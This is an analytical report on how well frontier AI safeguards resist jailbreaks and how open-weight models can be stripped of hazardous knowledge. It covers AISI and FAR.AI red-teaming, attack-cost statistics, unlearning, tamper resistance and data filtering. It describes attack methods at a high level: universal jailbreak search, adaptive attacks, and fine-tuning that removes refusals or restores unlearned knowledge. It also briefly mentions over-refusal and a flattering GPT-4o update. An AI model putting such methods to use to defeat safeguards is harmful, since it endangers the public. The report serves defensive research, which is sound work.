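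GPT-5.6 followed in the summer. According to a summary of its system card by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning partial inside knowledge of the defences, so an ordinary user would probably need longer. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but that doesn't rule out new ones.

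OpenAI explains in the same system card why it concentrates on universal jailbreaks. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI argues that the effort an attack takes grows exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. As with layered safeguards, the effort grows this way only if a failure forces the attacker to start over. An attacker who can return to the last successful step needs far fewer tries.

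Anthropic tested the second situation on Claude Fable 5, released in June. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that an automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back whenever the model blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. A public bug bounty of about 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks and no universal one. These are strong results, but they come from the developer, and finding no universal jailbreak in a bounty is weaker evidence than finding none after an attack by AISI's experts would be.

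OpenAI also reports progress in *Path to Astra*. Its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but a refusal rate on a developer's own tests doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a new attack.

### What the extra hours are worth

AISI argues that safeguards give defenders time to prepare, though it doesn't expect them to prevent all misuse. Developing a model with a given ability becomes cheaper every year, so people will eventually be able to get that ability from a system without good safeguards. Protecting the most capable and widely used models delays this. Defenders can use the delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to repair software or strengthen other precautions.

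In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If users can remove the safeguards from the open-weight models, even perfect protection of the closed ones may delay cyber misuse by only months.

### Grades by domain

For biological misuse, the grade for jailbreak resistance is "partial" on the best-defended closed models. AISI, an outside body, has confirmed that some of them take hours of expert work to break, but its experts broke every one they had attacked by December 2025. This is compatible with the earlier grade of "established" against casual misuse, because someone who gives up after a few requests won't develop a new attack.

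Cyber misuse also gets a partial grade, but on less evidence. The best results for the newest models come from their developers, and AISI repeatedly broke the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 before launch. Cyber misuse may remain harder to block than biological misuse because much legitimate security work resembles an attack.

For most other kinds of misuse, resistance to jailbreaks is at best partial against casual users. It is unsolved against experienced attackers, since experts needed only ten minutes to break a model's safeguards, compared with five hours for the same model's biology safeguards. In open-weight models, it is unsolved for every kind of misuse, because users can remove the refusals instead of using a jailbreak.

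## A leaderboard that prices attacks on model safeguards

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, measures resistance to jailbreaks in dollars rather than in hours of expert work. For its AI Security Leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026, it ran the same attacks against models from four companies and estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the first results.

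### Building and screening 1,500 attacks

The attacks combine 67 known techniques, most of which FAR.AI adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Each attack uses one of 23 ways of presenting a harmful request, such as a fictional framing, and may add a persona, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message. FAR.AI drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. All 1,500 attacks were static.

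The test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical information without giving a reason, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half make the harmful purpose obvious.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI used a three-stage screen, applied separately to each model and domain.

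1. The attack faces eight of the domain's requests and must succeed on at least half.
2. It faces 24 new requests and must again succeed on at least half.
3. It faces all 72 requests. If it succeeds on at least 75%, it counts as a universal jailbreak.

An attack counts if it passes in just one domain. Three automatic graders check whether an answer complies with the request, stays on the subject, and contains enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. An answer must satisfy all three, which guards against counting jailbreaks where the model appears to comply but gives little harmful detail, a problem that inflated results in older studies.

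### Two models broke and two held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,000 |

These counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert's pool was half the size. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had also found. Timm and colleagues report that the two methods ranked the weak spots of Grok and Gemini in nearly the same order.

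Luck can't explain the difference between the models. If 1.8% of random attacks had worked on Claude Fable 5, as they did on Gemini, the chance of all 1,000 failing would have been less than one in ten million. The test also meets Kaur's condition for treating failed attacks as good news, because the same attacks beat two weaker defences hundreds of times.

Without a jailbreak, all four models did well. FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests ten times. Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none. All 17 were technical requests with no stated purpose. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, however, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave says that once an attacker has jailbroken a model, openly malicious requests are barely harder to get answered than disguised ones.

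The cost estimates list no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Gleave says this is because companies began with biology and safeguards take about a year to refine. Grok's history fits this explanation. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

FAR.AI's own launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overlooks this result when it describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". That figure is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and most of the random attacks worked in only one. On the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) went further in *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов*, promising readers instructions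 for a nuclear bomb for $58, although nobody at FAR.AI had checked whether any of the answers were correct.

### What goes into the price

The $58 average is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. At that price, the whole search cost about $3,700 on Grok, compared with $5,000 on Gemini.

An attacker pays the developer's ordinary rate for each request, so the cost per jailbreak reflects the model's price as well as its safeguards. FAR.AI found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks on Grok as on Gemini, but each one cost 4.8 times as much on Gemini because the search was also cheaper on Grok. If Google halved its prices, the cost of attacking Gemini would halve too, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

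The figure leaves out the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so Timm and colleagues advise against reading it as an absolute price for attackers who don't have the toolkit. The figure also leaves out accounts that an attacker might lose to bans, though Gleave thinks bans are a weak deterrent for now because resellers sell new accounts cheaply.

Attackers usually need only one jailbreak, and 63 variations on a single trick are less useful than 63 different ones. Timm and colleagues therefore calculate a second cost, for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first success. The formula is roughly

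cost = price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried,

with an increase if the successful combinations closely resemble each other. A thrifty attacker screens each combination on eight requests and runs the full test of 103 only if it passes. A blind attacker runs the full test every time.

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
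|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, thrifty | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, blind | $719 | Over $14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, thrifty | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind | $3,300 | Over $14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, either attacker | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

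Grok's weakest domain differs between the two measures. The launch post says it is cyber, where the simple average is only $24, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok's safeguards were broken. The penalty for near-duplicates may explain the difference. The models rank in the same order on both measures, and Timm and colleagues found that the ranking also stayed the same under every change they made to the formula's settings.

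The "more than a hundredfold" gap in the launch post is between $58 on the first measure and $14,000 on the second. On the second measure alone, a thrifty attacker's median cost across the five domains is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini, so $14,200 is about 87 times the Grok figure and about 36 times the Gemini figure.

A price also doesn't measure the damage a jailbreak could do, which Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks is meant to measure. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum has since proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gained, breadth and ease of use. Companies currently make such judgements privately. Gleave says one developer dismissed a serious universal jailbreak as "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as a top priority.

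### How finding nothing becomes $14,000

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had nothing to average. It used a standard piece of statistics instead, which a simplified example can illustrate (the example isn't from FAR.AI's report). Suppose a fraction p of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks against some model. The chance that 1,000 random picks include none of them is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when

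p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the combinations work. Statisticians call this the rule of three because, for large samples, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

If at most 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker choosing at random has to try at least 334 on average. Timm and colleagues use the same rule in their formula and multiply by the cost of testing each combination, which gives $14,200.

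They describe this as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, but the calculation gives a minimum only for average spending. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within the first 100 tries.

The bound also seems too high for an attacker who saves money by screening combinations first. Screening made Grok and Gemini about five to eleven times cheaper to break, but the bound stays near $14,200 whether the screen uses no requests or 30, so it appears to assume a full test of every combination. On a well-defended model, nearly every combination should fail the screen after eight requests instead of using all 103. The report's formula would then give a bound of around $1,100. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still be the most expensive of the four to attack, but by a much smaller factor.

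A limit of 0.3% would also allow 300,000 undiscovered jailbreaks among the more than 100 million possible combinations. The expert's 500 failures make such a large number less likely, but they can't be used in the formula because the expert didn't choose at random. The limit doesn't apply to techniques outside FAR.AI's collection.

### The grader's mistakes

FAR.AI checked its automatic graders against 600 answers labelled by members of its red team. Together the graders missed 23.6% of the true successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. The miss rate was 28.5% before a second review of the labels. The reviewers didn't see the earlier verdicts, but they looked only at answers on which the graders and the first labeller had disagreed, so the review could raise agreement between the graders and the labels but not lower it.

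These errors make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. As another example that FAR.AI doesn't give, suppose the average error rates apply to every attack, and an attack truly succeeds on a fraction x of requests. The graders will record a success rate of

0.764x + 0.023(1 − x).

An attack has to truly work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% score needed to count as universal. One that works on 90% would score 69%, and even one that works on every request would score only 76.4%.

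The averages can't apply everywhere, though. If they did, nearly all of the expert's 385 universal jailbreaks on Grok would have to be almost perfect, which is hard to believe. The graders probably miss fewer successes when an attack produces full, detailed answers.

The miss rate also varied by domain, from 11.4% in cyber to 33.3% in biology. At those rates, an attack would need a true success rate of about 85% to pass in cyber, while in biology even a perfect attack would score 67% on average and usually fail. So some of the safeguards' apparent strength in biology may come from grader misses. Some of it is real, though, because Grok's service blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model wrote anything, and Gemini's blocked more than 97%. Neither blocked any plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks this way.

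Missed jailbreaks are unlikely to change the ranking. The hand-labelled answers included 100 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are closely related to the two models that withstood the attacks, and the reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in those 200 answers.

### A floor for safeguards

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if none of the known or easily discovered versions of these jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues call this a minimum because other developers already use defences that stop such attacks, so a company whose model fails has neglected available protection. Meeting the standard doesn't show that a model is secure.

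The leaderboard's biggest omission is adaptive attacks, which broke most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Timm and colleagues left them out because running a separate search against each live model for so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. But these are the attacks most likely to beat the two models that resisted the attacks tested. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Static attempts to disguise a request almost never worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining failures.

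AISI's experts broke the cyber safeguards of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 before launch, but FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or for the GPT-5.6 model it tested. OpenAI had repaired the reported weaknesses before FAR.AI's tests, so the results don't strictly conflict. However, according to Penligent's summary of the GPT-5.6 system card, AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar methods. Gleave himself estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break the best-defended models.

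OpenAI reports spending over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at a dollar per GPU hour, that search would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000 bound.

FAR.AI didn't assess whether the answers were accurate. Its labellers checked that an answer was specific enough for an expert to evaluate, but they weren't weapons experts. Timm and colleagues argue that accuracy wouldn't change the ranking, because the gap is so large and because jailbreaks now reduce the strongest models' abilities only slightly. They plan to measure accuracy in later versions. The test also leaves out fraud, harassment and all other harms outside the five domains, as well as models working as agents with tools.

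The leaderboard also doesn't score over-refusal, so a model that refused everything would share first place. Fable 5's service blocked all of the plain harmful requests before the model answered, which suggests a very wide safety margin. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, the service treated the question as biology and passed it to a less capable model.

Whether a model resisted attack depends on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced one shortly after the model's launch and that Anthropic denied it was real. FAR.AI's fixed threshold helps because it applies equally to every company. However, FAR.AI isn't a complete outsider. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that it also tests models for developers before release. It gave the companies an unredacted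 copy of its report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their defences.

Against attackers who recombine public techniques without adapting them, the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come close to the grade "established". An outside group tested them, the same attacks worked elsewhere, and both models were in routine use. The main gap in the evidence is that the rate of false alarms is unknown. Against attackers who adapt, the grade remains "partial". Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also get a "partial" grade because they refused nearly all plain requests and resisted the biology attacks, but failed under known conditions in the other four domains.

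Future passes may be weaker evidence, because companies can now train against FAR.AI's collection of techniques. Even so, Gleave now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs long, detailed help, after a decade of mostly believing that this kind of robustness was unattainable. For such an attack to work, the model has to understand the harmful request and keep cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor detecting it.

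### Why leaderboards disagree

A leaderboard from the Qatar Computing Research Institute ranks some of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models above Claude. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 models for the leaderboard. The ranking is surprising because, according to Gleave, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model.

The main explanation is that aiXamine measures much more than resistance to jailbreaks. That is one of its nine groups of tests, and the others include factual accuracy, privacy, fairness, secure coding and over-refusal. There are 46 tests in all. If all nine groups count equally, a 45-point lead on jailbreaks adds only five points to the overall score, and a 45-point deficit on over-refusal cancels it. Deniz and colleagues found that such trade-offs are common. One model scored 99.3 for safety alignment but refused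 a third of harmless requests.

Reordering the models under 10,000 random sets of weights left the broad tiers much the same but changed the order within each tier. The ranking of closely placed models therefore depends partly on whose priorities set the weights.

The jailbreak tests also differ. aiXamine uses three older public ones, which developers have had plenty of time to train against. One of them rewrites its attacks in response to the model, which makes it tougher in that respect than FAR.AI's static suite. Deniz and colleagues tested models as companies serve them, with their filters on, but did not test what happens after someone downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusal behavior. FAR.AI left open-weight models out of its first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them.

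Even among jailbreak tests, models can rank differently depending on the kind of attack. Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with attacks that develop over several turns. The multi-turn attacks had success rates more than 54 percentage points higher than single messages against Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, but lower rates against three Amazon models. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the multi-turn success rate by about 45 points, so two testers can get very different results from the same model if they use different settings.

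Small differences in score can also look important in a ranked list. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security vendor F5, ranks Grok 4.7 third and Qwen 3.8-Max sixth, both ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but only 2.3 points out of 100 separate second place from sixth. The rankings also cover newer versions of Grok and Claude than FAR.AI tested, so they don't directly contradict its results.

A buyer who needs a useful assistant may prefer a measure that penalises models both for answering harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that does this on 1 December. The index also includes a test of whether models still refuse harmful requests when common attack techniques are used. A government worried about weapons would learn more from FAR.AI's domain results.

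### Results for newer models

FAR.AI promised to update its leaderboard with each major release, but it appears to have published no results for the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models by early December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers these models. It measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, using attacks from public competitions.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
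|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because breaking a model on one request is much easier than finding a jailbreak that works on 75% of a domain. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst on the tracker overall. Among the closed models in the table, Google's is still easier to break than OpenAI's, but only by a factor of two to four. Google may have improved its safeguards since July. Attacks developed by competing people may also get through the best defences more often than FAR.AI's fixed combinations did, which would narrow the gap even if nothing had changed at Google.

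## Removing dangerous knowledge from downloadable models

The models on FAR.AI's leaderboard run on computers that their developers control. A company that releases an open-weight model gives up that control, so users can drop its filters and remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards. The developer also can't stop misuse by banning accounts or see what people ask, because they can run a copy on their own machines without an account. OpenAI was able to withdraw an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but it can't withdraw downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over 3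 million downloads a month.

The remaining option is to release a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, so that it can reveal little even when it doesn't refuse to answer. A developer can try to remove the knowledge from a finished model (unlearning), train the model so that later fine-tuning doesn't restore the knowledge (tamper resistance), or leave hazardous texts out of the training data (data filtering).

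None of these methods can stop every attacker. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. The realistic aim is to make the removed knowledge expensive to recover without destroying useful skills in related subjects.

### Unlearning and the WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first public test for unlearning hazardous knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost over $200,000 to develop; later papers use 3,668 questions. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the experts who wrote the questions asked about closely related knowledge instead. They also withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish.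 Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, which trains the model on hazardous and ordinary texts together. It minimises

‖M(x) − (M₀(x) + c·h)‖² + α · ‖M(y) − M₀(y)‖²,

where x is a hazardous text and y an ordinary one. M is the internal activity of the model during unlearning, written as a list of numbers, and M₀ is the activity of the original model. The direction h is the difference between the original's activity when a prompt describes it as a novice in the subject and when a prompt describes it as an expert. The first term therefore pushes the model to process hazardous text as a novice would, with c setting how far. The second term keeps its processing of ordinary text the same,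 and α sets how much that matters. Later tests mostly used a version called RMU, which pushes the activity towards random noise instead.

The first results looked very good. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The method was less precise on closely related topics, and the score on introductory virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. Li and colleagues also ran an automated jailbreak against a larger model. It succeeded against the original within 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500.

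They designed the method for models that a company hosts and didn't claim that it would protect open-weight models. In their own test, fine-tuning restored the cybersecurity score. They warn in their discussion of limitations that malicious users could "trivially" put the knowledge back into a downloadable model.

Six months later, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that users might not need hazardous material to recover the removed knowledge. They fine-tuned protected versions of Zephyr-7B on just ten examples unrelated to that knowledge. The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions.

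| Protection | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | Not applicable |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO, another unlearning method | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model advanced virology, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Łucki and colleagues also raised the RMU model's score to 64.7% by altering its internal activity without changing its parameters. On this evidence, unlearning had much the same weakness as ordinary refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in place by design.

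### Knowledge that is gone and knowledge that is hidden

A model that does badly on WMDP may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it and fail to use it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish these cases. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. The fine-tuning couldn't have taught the model those 157, so a higher score on them would mean that the model still had the knowledge after unlearning.

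Their measure is

recovery rate = score of the unlearned model / score of the original model,

with both scores taken on the 157 facts after the same fine-tuning. For knowledge from the models' original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tested, as long as unlearning hadn't badly damaged the model's other abilities.

This rate slightly overstates the recovery, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scores 65% on four-choice questions, a model that knows nothing would have a recovery rate of 38%, because guessing gives a score of 25%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 57%, which is still roughly 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

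Deeb and Roger also found that some earlier tests may have been too easy. Researchers sometimes fine-tune a model on invented facts, then test whether unlearning removes them. Unlearning tends to look more robust on these facts than on what the model learned in its original training, which is where hazardous knowledge comes from.

Proving that knowledge is gone from a model is much harder than proving that it is hidden. One successful recovery proves that it is hidden, but a failed attempt may only mean that the recovery method was too weak. Li and colleagues trained simple programs to read the answers from their unlearned models' internal activity. The programs did little better than guessing, which the researchers took as a sign that their unlearning method did more than mask the knowledge. Comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the hazardous texts would give better evidence.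 If the unlearned model regains the knowledge much faster than the other model learns it, some of the knowledge was probably still there.

Even fully removing knowledge from a model doesn't guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs mathematical examples in which a model contains no information about the excluded data, yet a single step of fine-tuning recovers it. Real models may behave differently, but developers of open-weight models still need to measure both whether the knowledge is there and how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to get a capable model.

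Research on unlearning often measures neither. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that work on methods that change a model's parameters relies on the assumption that a question-and-answer test is enough to show what knowledge remains. For instance, *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, still measures hazardous knowledge by accuracy on WMDP questions, using the same 2023 model that Li and colleagues used.

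*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (November 2026) reports the newest negative result. It looked for an unlearning method that met three requirements: a developer could apply it after discovering a dangerous capability, it would resist attempts to undo it, and it would leave other skills intact. None of the methods it tested met all three, even when the capabilities to be removed were harmless stand-ins such as factual recall and running code. Unlearning therefore keeps its earlier grades of unsolved for open-weight models and partial for hosted ones.

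### Training a model to resist retraining

Because ordinary unlearning is easy to undo, a developer can try to train the model in advance to resist the attack. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning. In each round, the training program simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps and measures how well the attacked version handles hazardous text. It then adjusts the pre-attack model so that the next simulated attacker will do worse. After 750 rounds, the hazardous knowledge should be hard to recover.

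In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that minimise

λ₁ · (average of L₁(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ · L₂(θ).

L₁ is low when the model's predictions on hazardous text are still very uncertain after the attack. L₂ is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities before the attack. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, in 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. With TAR, the score was 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them. With RMU, it rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. TAR also reduced the model's general ability, lowering its score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

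The average of 35.2% is a misleading measure of security, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. If four of the 26 attacks had fully restored the knowledge and the other 22 had had no effect, the average would still have been under 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues reported, though, that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning, and suggested that further work could easily fix this.

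Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR in December 2024 in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. By then, the claim for TAR had grown to resisting up to 5,000 steps. They took three attacks from the original paper, which had reported that two failed completely and the third reached about 45%. They ran each attack five times, varying the program's random choices, and the best run of each scored above 60%. Two members of the team, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, later worked on the retest of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

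RepNoise, a similar defence, failed in much the same way. Its inventors had reported that a model protected by it still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the order, the worst of five runs produced a model about as harmful as one with no defence at two of the three main training settings.

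Other modest changes also weakened the defences. Both did worse when Qi and colleagues replaced the inventors' training software with a widely used package. Even before any fine-tuning, changing the format of the questions in the standard test raised the score of an early version of TAR from about 25% to over 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues had meanwhile released a version without this weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. It also complied with 32.2% of the harmful requests in one general test, up from 22.2%, perhaps because the new training had weakened its earlier refusals.

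TAR seems to have worked partly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable. Like the image classifiers that hid their gradients, it hindered a particular attack without removing the underlying weakness.

Qi and colleagues compare such defences to safes rather than dismissing them as useless. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't mean that the safe is impossible to open. A similar claim for a model would specify how much fine-tuning it withstands, on what data and with which training settings.

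Outsiders have confirmed tamper resistance only up to several hundred steps of fine-tuning, according to Casper and colleagues, although the defences' inventors often report thousands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same limit. Defences against fine-tuning can have other weaknesses. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used well-known attacks that nobody had systematically tried on these defences, and raised attack success rates on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

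Tamper resistance added after the original training does not yet reliably withstand people who try to remove it. Policy writing has been slow to reflect this. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing open-weight models, still cited TAR as showing "promise" more than a year after the retest, though it called such methods early-stage.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

Data filtering starts earlier, before the model has learned anything. In the largest open experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a team from the research nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter first searches every document for terms from a list of hazardous biology topics. In the full version, a document with at least two of these terms goes to a small classifier, which decides whether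 to remove it. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document that the word search finds, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to repair the WMDP benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on its biology questions. Three language models could guess the right answer to about a third of the questions from the options alone, so they dropped those questions. They also made a harder test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The two tests sometimes gave different results. For example, one attack on the filtered models' internal activity was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed on the harder test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect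 that the attack taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best defences added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't restore the hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text.

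Filtering doesn't help when somebody gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool might find such texts itself. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model prevented it from using the abstracts to answer, but no combination of defences tested stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

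How serious this gap is depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest it may add little, since someone with a search tool could read the same pages. But a novice may not understand them. A model that knows nothing about a subject may also be worse at finding the right pages, as human novices are. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When Maini and colleagues filtered toxic and harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes less robust to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't state the facts, but a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. O'Brien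 and colleagues also trained models on false information about biological threats, but this gave no clear improvement over filtering alone.

### What 10,000 steps cost an attacker

Resisting 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is limited protection, because each of these attacks took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips. The post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, on a forum for effective altruists, estimates the cost at about $200. Larger models would cost more to fine-tune, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps grows with model size.

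Good training text may be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, and they estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something similar. Texts about actual weapons would probably be harder to find than the research papers in this collection. Nobody has measured how good the texts would need to be, so the cost of an attack is very uncertain.

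A newer method, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), increases the amount of text needed to teach a model the removed knowledge. It filters the training data and also interrupts the original training with steps that make the model worse at predicting the unwanted texts. The experiments used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

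If the same factor applied to the 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* tests, an attacker would need over 6 billion tokens. At the same price, the computing would still cost only about $4,000. Finding that much useful text on a narrow and dangerous subject could be a much bigger obstacle, unless repeating a smaller collection works nearly as well. The factor may be quite different for larger models and other subjects.

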